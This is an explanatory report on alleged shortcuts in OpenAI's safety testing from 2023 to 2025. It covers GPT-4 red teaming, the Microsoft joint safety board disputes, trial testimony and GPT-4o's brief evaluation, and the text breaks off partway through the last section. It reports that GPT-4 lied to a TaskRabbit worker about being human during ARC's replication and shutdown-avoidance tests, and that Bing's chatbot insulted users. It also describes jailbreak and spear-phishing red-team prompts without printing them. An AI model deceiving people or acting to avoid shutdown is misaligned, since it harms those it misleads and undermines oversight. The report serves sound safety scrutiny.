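# Reported shortcuts in OpenAI's pre-deployment safety testing, 2023 to 2025

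## What OpenAI had promised to do before releasing a model

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, trains large language models and releases them to the public. Between 2023 and 2025, journalists, former employees and former directors reported that it had rushed, skipped or failed to publish safety checks before releasing new models. Some reports concerned how few days testers had. Others concerned a launch that had allegedly bypassed a review board, or a model released without a safety report.

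Each report raises the questions of whether the event happened and whether it broke a promise. A short test broke a promise only if OpenAI had promised a longer one. Whether the model was dangerous is a separate question, because a company can skip a check on a harmless model or release a harmful one after completing every check.

A pre-deployment evaluation is a test, run before release, of what a model can do and how it behaves. In red teaming, people look for a model's weaknesses by trying to make it do harmful things. A system card is a company's published report on its safety tests of a model and their results.

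Outsiders know about these checks from four kinds of evidence, which deserve different weight. When OpenAI admits a fact it would rather not concede, that is strong evidence that the thing happened, though the company picks the wording. Witnesses who testify under oath risk a perjury charge if they lie, but memories fade and witnesses in a lawsuit often have a side. A published document, such as a policy or a system card, shows what its author wrote and when, but doesn't prove that the company did what it wrote. This category also includes signed first-hand accounts, whose weight depends on how much the writer was in a position to see. The reporter usually knows who an anonymous source is but the reader doesn't, so the weight of anonymous claims depends largely on how many sources there were and whether a document later confirmed what they said.

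### GPT-4 and its six months of testing

People judged OpenAI's later launches against that of GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. Most of the public detail on GPT-4's testing comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*. Training ended in August 2022, and the company began recruiting outside experts to probe the model that month. It said it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and repeated improvement before the launch, and had begun some safety testing on earlier checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training) before that. It took this long partly because it worried that a race between companies would lower safety standards. OpenAI had asked expert forecasters what would reduce that risk, and delaying the launch by a further six months was among their answers.

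The six-month figure covers a cycle of testing, retraining and testing again, not how long anyone had the finished model. The outside experts worked first with early versions, including one that OpenAI called GPT-4-early, which followed instructions with minimal safeguards, and later with forerunners of the version that went on sale. OpenAI dated its own adversarial testing of the launch version to March 10, 2023, the month of the release.

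More than 50 experts took part in the red teaming, from fields including chemistry, biological risk, nuclear risk, cybersecurity, disinformation, law and healthcare. OpenAI used a definition of red teaming from earlier work, "a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities" by people who adopt an attacker's mindset. The testers started with a guess about which areas were riskiest, probed those, and returned for further rounds as the company added safeguards. OpenAI also ran automated tests. It gave the model prompts meant to draw out hate speech, self-harm advice or illicit advice, then used classifiers and human reviewers to count how often the unwanted content appeared, so that it could compare checkpoints.

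In testing, experts on weapons proliferation put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines, and found that the model could shorten some research by several hours without loss of accuracy. They could not get it to engineer new biochemical substances, and many of its longer answers were vague or wrong. OpenAI reported that, after retraining, the model was 82% less likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to answer requests for disallowed content. The company acknowledged that the red teaming was not a comprehensive evaluation of all possible risks, that its testers leaned towards academic and Western backgrounds, and that the system card did not cover image input or custom fine-tuning (extra training that adapts a model to a particular task).

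One test looked for autonomous behaviour. OpenAI gave early access to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became the independent organisation METR. ARC wanted to know whether GPT-4 could make money, copy itself to new servers and avoid being shut down. It connected the model to a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself, and tested it on parts of the larger task: carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person, installing an open-source language model on a new server and hiding its traces. In the best-known episode, the model got a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for small jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker asked whether it was a robot. The model reasoned in writing that it should not reveal that it was one and should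 invent an excuse, and it replied that it had a vision impairment.

ARC concluded that the versions it tested were ineffective at replicating on their own. This result was limited because ARC could not fine-tune the model and never had the version that OpenAI released, which had a longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) and solved problems better. OpenAI acknowledged both gaps and wrote that ARC would need to test the final version, with its own fine-tuning, before anyone could reliably judge the launched model, but released it anyway. The Federation of American Scientists, in *How Do OpenAI’s Efforts To Make GPT-4 “Safer” Stack Up*, quoted ARC as calling the testing so far "insufficient for many reasons". The evaluation team continued this work in December 2023 with *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues,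 2023), which named this cluster of abilities "autonomous replication and adaptation" and argued that measuring it could inform security and monitoring.

Other outsiders thought better of the effort than ARC did. Gaulkin (2023), in *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do…*, interviewed Lauren Kahn, a research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had tested the model for international security risks. She spent about 10 hours on it, mostly with a version without the safeguards, and did not find it "that scary". John Burden, who studies AI evaluation at Cambridge, told Gaulkin that such an extensive system card was quite novel. He also said that internal testing can put pressure on an organisation to "shove things under the rug".

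### What one tester saw

Nathan Labenz, a founder of the video company Waymark, gives a much less flattering account in *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, which he published in November 2023, days after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive. He says he received GPT-4 as a customer in August 2022, asked whether there was a safety review he could join, and then tested the model for two months at 80 hours a week. If those figures are right, he tested it for well over 600 hours, compared with Kahn's 10.

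The red team Labenz describes had about 30 members. Only half were engaged, and most had little skill at writing prompts, so they kept underestimating the model. OpenAI gave them little direction or feedback and no information about launch plans. The early version of the model did whatever the user asked. When Labenz played an anti-AI radical, it suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named them. Late in the project, OpenAI supplied a version that it expected to refuse requests in all the unsafe categories, but it still answered a question about how to kill the most people possible.

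Labenz told OpenAI that he supported releasing GPT-4 because he thought the good would outweigh the bad. But he also said that the company did not have the model under control, and that nothing he had seen in the red teaming suggested it was on track to. He asked whether OpenAI had set any preconditions for release, and OpenAI would not tell him. He then took his concerns to a member of the company's board, who had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had never used it. Soon afterwards OpenAI removed him from the red team for talking to people outside the company. The board member told him that she had heard he was "guilty of indiscretions" and that she would handle the matter internally.

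OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists Labenz among its testers, with the note that taking part is no endorsement of the company's deployment plans. His account covers the project only until the autumn of 2022, months before the launch. He counted 30 testers and OpenAI counted more than 50, but both can be right if the company kept recruiting after he left. The safeguards also improved before launch. The system card includes a prompt much like his, about killing the most people with one dollar, which the early version answered and the launch version refused. Labenz credited OpenAI with first trying its safeguards on the weaker GPT-3.5, in ChatGPT, and by late 2023 he thought the company had struck an impressive balance between adoption and safety.

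Two of his complaints still stand. His prompt for making the model carry out spear-phishing, a deception aimed at one chosen victim, kept working on every version of GPT-4 until GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023, and a subtler version worked on that model too. If his account of the board member is accurate, at least one person responsible for overseeing the company had no first-hand knowledge of its most powerful model more than two months after a customer had received it.

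GPT-4 set a precedent but did not bind OpenAI to repeat it. OpenAI wrote in the technical report that it was "committed to independent auditing", and pointed to the system card for "initial steps and ideas", but it did not promise later models six months, 50 experts, or an outside test for autonomy. A later launch could therefore fall far short of GPT-4's without breaking a promise, unless OpenAI had made one elsewhere.

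### The joint board with Microsoft

When GPT-4 came out, OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest partner, already had rules for reviewing certain models before release through a joint Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft ran GPT-4 in its own products. The public description of the board comes from a statement of October 26, 2023, which Microsoft (2023) prepared for the British government's AI Safety Summit. The companies set up the board's processes in 2021, which Microsoft described as "well ahead of regulation".

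Microsoft and OpenAI together defined capability thresholds, and a model that reaches one goes to the board for review before its "first release or downstream deployment". The review therefore also applies to a model that reaches the public inside another product. Staff of both companies prepare detailed papers for the board on how they have identified, measured and managed the risks, using adversarial testing and third-party evaluations "as appropriate". The review also covers the discovery of what the model can do. Microsoft wrote that the board had reviewed several frontier models, including GPT-4. Microsoft then runs a separate safety review of the model as it works in a particular product.

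Microsoft's account describes the board as joint but does not name its members, publish the thresholds or explain what happens if the two companies disagree. Without the thresholds, an outsider cannot tell which models had to go to the board, which makes it harder to assess later allegations that some launches went ahead without its approval.

### The White House commitments of July 2023

Four months after releasing GPT-4, OpenAI made its first public promises that were specific enough to check. On July 21, 2023, the White House announced voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The legal news service JD Supra described the commitments as non-binding. In the text, which OpenAI republished in full, the companies wrote that they intended the commitments to last until regulation covering the same issues came into force.

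Two of the eight commitments concern releases. The companies promised to conduct internal and external red teaming, drawing on independent experts, for all major public releases within scope. They said this testing should give significant attention to areas including biological and chemical risks, hacking, tool use and a model's capacity to copy itself. They also promised to publish a report for every significant new release within scope, covering the safety evaluations they had conducted, the model's important limitations and the results of adversarial testing. Companies usually meet this second commitment by publishing a system card.

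The commitments cover only releases "within scope", meaning models that are "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text gives GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 as examples of that frontier, but it is unclear whether the frontier is fixed as of July 2023 or rises with each new release. If it is fixed, any model better than GPT-4 needs a report, but if it rises, a company could leave out a model that was cheaper or faster than its rivals but no more capable overall. The text also sets no minimum length for the testing and no deadline for the report, though publishing a safety report long after the model's public release would defeat much of its purpose.

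### The Preparedness Framework of December 2023

OpenAI made its most detailed promises in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, issued on December 18, 2023. The framework contains the company's own rules for catastrophic risk, which it defined as risk that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or severely harm or kill many people. It does not cover ordinary faults, such as biased or false answers.

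The framework has four risk categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. A model receives a rating of low, medium, high or critical in each category, and the threshold for release lies between medium and high.

| Category | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Makes attackers much more productive at key steps, for example by more than halving the time | Develops valuable exploits against hardened targets without human help, or executes such an attack from a detailed plan |
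| CBRN | Gives existing experts meaningfully better help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a new kind of threat, or gives such help to anyone with basic training in the field |
| Persuasion | Matches typical human writing, such as a newspaper opinion piece | Matches a person able to change opinion across a whole country |
| Model autonomy | Chains varied actions and acquires resources, such as a rented server, or completes well-specified coding tasks on a small project | Carries out open-ended, novel machine-learning work that would be a significant step towards improving itself |

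OpenAI called these thresholds speculative and expected to refine them.

OpenAI promised to give each model two sets of grades, one before safeguards ("pre-mitigation") and one with them in place. For the pre-mitigation grades, it would look for the worst case it knew of by testing the plain model with carefully made prompts and also testing versions fine-tuned for the particular misuse. A model with extra training in biology, for example, may show abilities that ordinary questions do not bring out. ARC had been unable to test fine-tuned versions of GPT-4. OpenAI also promised to run the evaluations before, during and after training, including whenever effective computing power more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough occurred.

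Only a model whose level after safeguards is medium or below may go out. A model at high may not, though OpenAI may continue to develop it; at critical, further development has to stop as well, apart from work that makes the model safer. The framework implies that the worst category decides, because a high grade in any one of them is enough to block a release. An article by the education company DeepLearning.AI, *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*, put it directly: a model's score is its highest level in any category. (The same article misstates where the release line falls, so on that point the framework's own text is the one to follow.)

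Suppose a model, with its safeguards on, is graded medium for persuasion and low for cybersecurity, CBRN and autonomy. Its overall level is medium, the highest of the four grades, so OpenAI may release it. If the persuasion grade rose to high, the overall level would also be high, and OpenAI would have to delay the release until better safeguards lowered that grade. Restricting the model to trusted users could count as such a safeguard.

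Under the framework, the Preparedness team runs the tests and writes a monthly report. The Safety Advisory Group, whose members come from across the company, weighs the evidence and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision. The board of directors automatically receives the documents and may reverse the decision.

The advisory group is the weakest of these. The leadership appoints its members and chair after consulting the board, and can make decisions without the group, which OpenAI says "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". Launching a model rated high would break the framework, but launching one against the group's advice, or without it, would not in itself do so. In a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) still presented the group as its means of "structured oversight and decision making".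 OpenAI had created a stronger check above the leadership in September 2024, when it gave a safety committee of outside directors, led by the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, the power to delay launches over safety concerns (Fortune, 2024).

The framework also set no minimum number of days for testing. It required OpenAI to evaluate models with their safeguards in place, but did not specify that OpenAI had to test the exact checkpoint customers would get. It promised audits by qualified and independent third parties, at intervals set by the advisory group or when the leadership or the board asked for one, though in its worked scenarios OpenAI added the proviso "assuming qualified and effective auditors can be found". Reports and decisions were to be visible to the board and inside the company, but the framework did not require OpenAI to publish results with each major release.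 That duty came from the earlier White House commitments.

All of these promises were voluntary. The Federation of American Scientists observed that when GPT-4 came out, AI companies were mostly free to decide for themselves whether a system was safe enough to release. Neither the White House text nor the framework gave an outside body the power to stop a launch. OpenAI called the framework a "living document", which left the company free to change the rules, and it rewrote them in April 2025.

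## Disputes over the OpenAI and Microsoft safety board, 2022 and 2023

The earliest disputed checks are reviews by the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI and Microsoft set up to examine certain models before release. People who had worked at OpenAI or sat on its board of directors alleged that Sam Altman, the chief executive, told the directors that the safety board had approved changes to GPT-4 when it had not. They also alleged that Microsoft tried GPT-4 on users in India without the safety board's approval, and that Altman wrongly told a colleague that OpenAI's lawyers had excused a new model from review. These events preceded OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, issued in December 2023, so the relevant standard is the safety board's own rule that a model reaching the agreed thresholds goes to review before its first release or its use in another product.

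The public learned of these disputes late, mostly because of the dispute over Altman's dismissal. OpenAI's directors dismissed him in November 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave almost no detail, and he was back within days. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University who had voted to remove him, explained her reasons on a podcast in May 2024. She accused Altman of "withholding information, misrepresenting things that were happening at the company", and in some cases of lying outright (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). None of her remarks quoted by Hetzner specifically concern the safety board. An essay on the company (digidai, 2026, *OpenAI 2024-2025*) includes a more closely related complaint, that Altman had given "inaccurate information about the small number of formal safety processes"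 at OpenAI. The essay attributes these words only to "the board", without a name or a date.

The details came from Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter. In March 2025 the newspaper published an excerpt from her forthcoming book about Altman, for which she had interviewed dozens of insiders, according to Al-Sibai in *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI*. The excerpt contains versions of all three allegations. Sworn testimony later covered one of them in detail.

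### Three enhancements to GPT-4

According to Hagey's excerpt, as DeepLearning.AI summarised it in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022 that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz gave the same figures in *OpenAI #12* and added that Altman had made the claim explicitly.

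GPT-4 was not yet public, so the directors could not have checked Altman's claim against a released product. According to Nathan Labenz, at least one of them had not used the model by that autumn. The directors depended on Altman and his staff to tell them what the safety board had decided. A false report would have mattered even if all three enhancements were harmless, because directors who believe that a review has taken place have no reason to ask for one.

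Hagey's most likely sources are the directors themselves, since few other people could have known both what Altman told them and what Toner found out afterwards. They would have been well placed to know, but they were not neutral. Toner had voted to dismiss Altman and lost her own seat as a director afterwards. Her podcast interview, ten months before Hagey's excerpt, is consistent with the story but adds little support, because she may be the source of both. Neither Mowshowitz nor DeepLearning.AI cites a document, such as minutes of the directors' meeting or a record of the safety board's decision.

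Altman could have been mistaken rather than lying. Toner testified in 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, that making AI models was "more like alchemy than chemistry". She said the safety board's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to The Verge's running coverage, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. If the early reviews were that loose, a chief executive might have taken an informal nod for an approval, though he would have had to make that mistake about two of the three enhancements. Her remark also lowers the value of the board's one approval, since a slapdash review can miss faults.

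Even if Hagey's version is accurate, it is not clear that anyone broke the safety board's rule, which covers what the companies release, not what a chief executive tells his directors. Releasing the two other enhancements without approval would have broken the rule if they met the thresholds for review. Neither summary describes what the enhancements were or what became of them, so outsiders cannot judge whether they were dangerous. The allegation about Altman's candour is serious, but it reveals almost nothing about the safety of GPT-4.

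### The Bing test in India

Microsoft launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine in February 2023, at first for a limited set of users, and it became notorious within days. In a long exchange with Kevin Roose, a columnist at the New York Times, the chatbot called itself Sydney, said it loved him and said it wanted to escape the search engine. Fortune (2023) then reported that users in India appeared to have encountered similar behaviour months earlier.

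Users in the Indian test had complained about the chatbot on a Microsoft support forum. Semafor reported in February 2023 that one user described being told by the chatbot that she was "irrelevant and doomed", and another wrote that Microsoft should either remove the bot or fix it completely. The customer service representative who answered seemed not to know what the complaint was about and asked whether it concerned Bing. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus drew attention to the Indian test. Futurism's *Beta Busted* dated some of the complaints to late November 2022, more than two months before the launch in the West.

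Microsoft first responded through Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of its advertising and web services, who wrote on Twitter that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later conceded that his team seemed to have missed some complaints. A Microsoft spokesperson then told Semafor that the company had begun testing a chat feature "based on earlier models in India in late 2020". Microsoft gave Futurism a similar statement, calling Sydney an old code name for a chat feature it had begun testing more than a year earlier.

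Microsoft tested the chatbot in India, and it insulted people during the test. The dispute is over which model it ran on, because an old Microsoft system might not have reached the thresholds for review. The test began in late 2020, so it cannot have started with GPT-4, which finished training almost two years later, but Microsoft could have changed the model while the test was running. In its statements of February 2023, the company did not specify which model the Indian users were talking to in November 2022, or whether "earlier models" meant its own or OpenAI's.

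In June 2024, the New York Times reported that some OpenAI employees believed the version of Bing that Microsoft had tested in India contained the unreleased GPT-4. Daniel Kokotajlo described the test to the newspaper. He had joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and resigned in April 2024, saying he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. Kokotajlo said he was told that Microsoft had not obtained the safety board's approval first. He said the board found out through a series of reports that Bing was acting strangely, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from offering it more widely. He considered this typical of OpenAI's safety procedures, which he said rarely seemed to slow anything down.

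Kokotajlo did not claim to have seen any of this himself. The identification of the model rests on what some employees believed, and the claim that approval was missing rests on what somebody told him. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that this was his only specific complaint in the article. He spoke under his own name, and he had been ready to give up equity worth about $1.7 million rather than sign an agreement not to criticise the company. That is good evidence that he was sincere, but his information was still second-hand.

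Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, rejected the account. He told the New York Times that the tests in India had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor to the safety board had reviewed and approved it.

Microsoft's statement was more definite than the previous year's, which mentioned only "earlier models", but the two do not contradict each other. Shaw's mention of a predecessor is harder to interpret, because Microsoft had told the British government that the joint board itself reviewed GPT-4, under processes dating from 2021. The review procedure may have existed before the board took its final name or form. If so, it is unclear which body should have approved a test in late 2022 and what its rules were at the time.

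Hagey agreed with Kokotajlo on the facts and also accused Altman of withholding information. According to DeepLearning.AI's summary of her account, Microsoft did test GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval, and Altman failed to tell OpenAI's directors. Mowshowitz put it more strongly, writing that Altman "allowed" Microsoft to launch the test. Letting a partner skip a review is much more serious than hearing about it later and keeping quiet. The milder version is safer to rely on because both summaries support it.

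Some circumstantial evidence also supports Kokotajlo and Hagey. OpenAI had given GPT-4 to at least one ordinary customer by August 2022, so its largest partner could plausibly have had the model by November. Microsoft was then three months from launching a search chatbot that used GPT-4, and a trial of the real product would have been a natural step. The behaviour the Indian users described also resembles what Roose and others encountered in February.

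But the resemblance is weaker evidence than it looks, because Microsoft had used the name Sydney, and some form of the chat feature, since before GPT-4 existed, and a similar design might have produced similar behaviour on top of a different model. Hagey's sources may also have been repeating the same talk inside OpenAI that Kokotajlo heard, in which case the two accounts are not independent. Microsoft knew which model ran in its product, but it also had an obvious interest in denying that it had bypassed a safety review, particularly one it had described to a government as an example of responsible practice. It is plausible that the Indian users were talking to GPT-4, but Kokotajlo's and Hagey's accounts do not prove it.

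If the test used an OpenAI model, it probably broke the safety board's rule as Microsoft later described it. Members of the public were using the chatbot through a Microsoft product, which looks like the "downstream deployment" that the rule covers. Microsoft might have replied that a limited trial is not a release. Either way, Microsoft would have been the company that skipped the review. OpenAI would share the blame because the safety board failed to act afterwards, if Kokotajlo was right, and because Altman did not tell the directors, if Hagey was right. If the test did not use an OpenAI model, there was no OpenAI release for the safety board to approve.

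The forum posts describe slight harm, mainly insults and bleak remarks from a search engine. The posts that Semafor and Futurism quoted show no sign of the dangers that had worried GPT-4's expert testers, such as help with weapons. The missed warning was more serious, because users had reported in November the kind of behaviour that embarrassed Microsoft in February. A company reading its own forum would have had more than two months to investigate. Semafor's reporter called it "bewildering" that Microsoft had not caught the more obvious flaws.

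*Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* (Business Standard, 2023), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that before the February launch OpenAI warned Microsoft about the risks of building a chatbot into Bing on an unreleased version of GPT-4, and that Microsoft went ahead. Those warnings concerned the public launch, not the Indian test. They fit poorly with Kokotajlo's picture of a company that did nothing, although he was speaking of the safety board and not of OpenAI as a whole. If Shaw was right that reviewers approved the early 2023 release, they approved a product about which one of the two partners had serious doubts, so their approval might mean little. Microsoft restricted the chatbot's responses only after the bad publicity.

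Mowshowitz thought it plausible that deploying Sydney had done broader harm by permanently affecting every later AI system, because text about the chatbot has since entered the data used to train new models. This argument is speculative, and it applies more to the February launch, which produced the famous conversations, than to the trial in India. It counts against the trial only if a proper review in 2022 would have led Microsoft to launch a better-behaved chatbot or to launch later.

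### GPT-4 Turbo and the lawyer's opinion

The evidence is better for the third allegation, which concerns GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in November 2023. Hagey reported that Altman had told Mira Murati, then the company's chief technology officer, that the legal department did not think the model had to go through the joint safety board. Altman made the claim on Slack, and Murati later shared a screenshot of it with the directors. According to Al-Sibai's summary, when Murati asked the lawyer concerned, he told her he had never said this.

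The screenshot had come through Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, who was also a director. In the autumn of 2023 the company's independent directors asked him to collect evidence about Altman, and he wrote them a 52-page memo in which he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". One section was titled "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". Jason is Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer, and the DSB is the Deployment Safety Board.

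Musk's lawsuit brought this memo to public attention. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued in 2024, alleging that the company had abandoned its charitable purpose to enrich insiders. Lawyers for Musk and OpenAI questioned Sutskever under oath on October 1, 2025. The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* shows that Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, asked him where this section of the memo had come from. He answered that every screenshot in it came from Murati. He said he had not spoken to Kwon about the matter and did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board.

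Eddy also asked whether Altman had supported or opposed a review of the model. Sutskever replied that he had thought he knew at the time, but realised in hindsight that his knowledge was secondhand. He added that he had not learned any new facts that changed his view, but had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

His answers reduce the number of independent sources for the event, which had appeared to be three: Hagey's excerpt, Sutskever's memo and the directors' suspicions. Sutskever had taken his information from Murati, and the directors had much of theirs from Sutskever and Murati. Mowshowitz thought that Murati was probably a key source for Hagey as well. The allegation rested on one person with direct knowledge and a Slack message that could show what Altman had written but not whether it was true.

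Murati's own testimony is therefore the main evidence. Jurors in Oakland, California, saw her recorded deposition on May 6, 2026, in the second week of the trial. The fullest report is *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026). Murati testified that Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman was telling the truth, she answered "No."

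She said that after speaking with Altman she checked with Kwon, who had joined OpenAI in 2021 as general counsel and was its chief strategy officer by the time of the trial. She found what she called "misalignment" between the two men, because Kwon's account differed from Altman's. She said she therefore had the safety board review the model, to be safe.

Murati knew firsthand what Altman and Kwon had each told her, but she was not describing a conversation between them that she had witnessed, so her "no" is an inference from the mismatch. The inference is reasonable, because Kwon was the lawyer whose opinion Altman had cited, and he gave her a different account when she asked him. Still, Altman may have misunderstood Kwon, or Kwon may not have been equally definite with Altman and Murati. Both Hagey's version of Kwon's denial, as Al-Sibai summarised it, and the version Peters reported depend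 on what Kwon told Murati.

She was not a fully disinterested witness, because she left OpenAI in 2024 and founded a competitor, Thinking Machines Lab. But her testimony does not read like an attempt to ruin Altman. She told the court that her criticism was "completely management related". *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports her saying that she had wanted him to stay on as chief executive in 2023 and had pressed the directors to justify his removal more fully. Her complaint was that he would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite. Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, also reported the exchange about the legal department. The article quoted a journalist's note that she answered "Not always", after a very long pause, when a lawyer asked whether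 she had found Altman candid and honest with her by the autumn of 2023.

On May 7, the day after jurors watched Murati's deposition, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo questioned David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, about how nonprofit organisations ought to behave. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Molo contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Murati's testimony supports the claim that Altman made the false statement, but contradicts the claim that there was no review, because she said she had made sure it took place.

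Schizer's evidence cannot resolve the conflict, because he did not witness the events and had no knowledge of what OpenAI did with GPT-4 Turbo. Molo described circumstances he expected to prove, and Schizer explained what they would mean if true. On that assumption, he said, a nonprofit's directors could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, because AI safety was a core part of OpenAI's mission. He also said it would be unacceptable for a chief executive to fail to give directors complete and reliable information. His view of a director's duty is useful, particularly for the dispute over the three enhancements. Musk's lawyers had hired him at $1,500 an hour, and he estimated his fees so far at $300,000 to $375,000.

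Molo's statements were not evidence either. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who presided, instructed jurors during the trial that lawyers' questions and statements are not facts, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The sworn account of the executive who says she sent the model for review deserves far more trust than a lawyer's claim.

Peters did not report when the review took place or how it ended, so Murati's evidence doesn't strictly exclude a review after the launch, though it would be strange for her to describe that as playing safe. Peters also did not name the model. Its identification as GPT-4 Turbo comes from Hagey and from Eddy's questions to Sutskever about "the Turbo matter". The accounts almost certainly concern the same episode, since they all involve Murati, Kwon and a disputed exemption from the same safety board.

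The rule may not have required a review of GPT-4 Turbo, though Musk's lawyers suggested that it clearly did. Mowshowitz, a severe critic of Altman, wrote in 2025 that a decision not to send the model to the safety board "was not crazy", and objected instead to a lie about the lawyer's opinion. He seems to have assumed that the model had skipped the review, as Murati's testimony was not yet public. He did not explain why skipping it would have been defensible, but one possible reason is that the board had already reviewed GPT-4, and the new model was a version of it. Outsiders cannot tell whether the newer version crossed one of the unpublished thresholds. Murati's wish "to be safe" suggests that the answer may not have been obvious inside the company.

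If she got the model reviewed before its release, OpenAI followed the rule, whatever Altman had told her. The worst criticism of the process would then be that it depended on an executive doubting her chief executive and asking a lawyer, when a less suspicious colleague might have accepted the Slack message.

None of these witnesses alleged that GPT-4 Turbo was dangerous, but the subtler version of Labenz's phishing prompt still worked on it after the safety board's review.

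### Altman's answers and the verdict

Altman took the stand on May 12, 2026. Molo asked whether he was completely trustworthy, and he answered, "I believe so." Asked whether he had misled people he did business with, he said, "I do not think so." Molo then raised the accusations of Sutskever, Murati, Toner and another former director, Tasha McCauley, which by Molo's account included lying about OpenAI's safety processes. Altman disagreed with Molo's characterisation of the testimony and asked to see it, but accepted that trust between him and the directors had broken down. Molo attributed to McCauley the charge that Altman had created a "toxic culture of lying". Altman said he was not aware of it "in those words". Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* quoted him as calling himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson".

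He was a little more forthcoming with his own lawyer. He said he had not been trying to deceive the directors and felt bad about the "misunderstandings" that had led to his dismissal.

In these answers, Altman denied intending to deceive, but he did not deny telling the directors something untrue. His answers are therefore compatible with Hagey's story of the three enhancements if he made an honest mistake. They do not cover the GPT-4 Turbo dispute, because the person he allegedly misinformed was Murati, an executive, not a director. Neither KTVU nor Axios reported an answer from him on what Kwon had or had not told him.

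Other witnesses described the directors' distrust but did not address the three episodes. McCauley said in a recorded deposition that the directors had come to have "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", and listed resistance to oversight among their concerns. Shivon Zilis, also a former director, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" that ChatGPT was released in 2022 without any communication to the board, according to Khaleej Times. Toner had already complained in 2024 that she and her colleagues learned of that launch on Twitter. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so she was not a neutral witness, but her account agrees with Toner's. Together, their accounts make it easier to believe that Altman would leave directors uninformed about a test in India, but they are not evidence that he did.

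Zico Kolter, who leads the directors' safety committee, testified in OpenAI's defence that in his experience the company had not put profit ahead of safety, and that about 200 people there worked on safety. But Kolter became a director in August 2024, so he could not speak from experience about the joint board's reviews in 2022 and 2023. Rosie Campbell, a former employee who had worked on OpenAI's preparations for more powerful AI, told the jury she had worried that the directors who joined after Altman's return lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the ones they replaced.

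On May 18, 2026, the nine jurors took less than two hours to side with OpenAI. They found that Musk had missed the deadline for filing his lawsuit, which was two to three years depending on the claim. The jury's role was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict the same day and dismissed Musk's claims. Musk said he would appeal.

OpenAI won the case because Musk had sued too late. The jury did not have to decide whether Altman had told Murati the truth about Kwon's opinion, or told the directors the truth about GPT-4, so its verdict does not settle those accusations. Musk had sued OpenAI for breach of a charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and Microsoft for aiding and abetting, and he sought about $150 billion in damages. None of these claims was about the safety board, but his lawyers used the disputes over safety reviews to attack Altman's honesty and to argue that OpenAI had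 strayed from its mission. Even a judgment in Musk's favour might have left open what the Indian users had been talking to in November 2022, or which two enhancements the safety board had not approved.

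## GPT-4o: one week of testing before the May 2024 launch

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on May 13, 2024. The launch was the company's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, which it had issued five months earlier. In July, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the framework's evaluations into one week to meet a launch date its leaders had already set.

An anonymous representative of OpenAI's Preparedness team defended the team's work but confirmed that the evaluations had taken one week. By contrast, OpenAI never conceded the central fact in the disputes over the joint board with Microsoft. Three people familiar with the matter, who spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation, told the Post that members of the safety team had felt pressure to speed through the tests. The dispute is over whether a week was enough and how much other testing OpenAI did.

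### A date before a result

The representative said he realised in April that time would be short. He spoke to company leaders, including Mira Murati, and they agreed on a "fallback plan". If the evaluations of the final model showed anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

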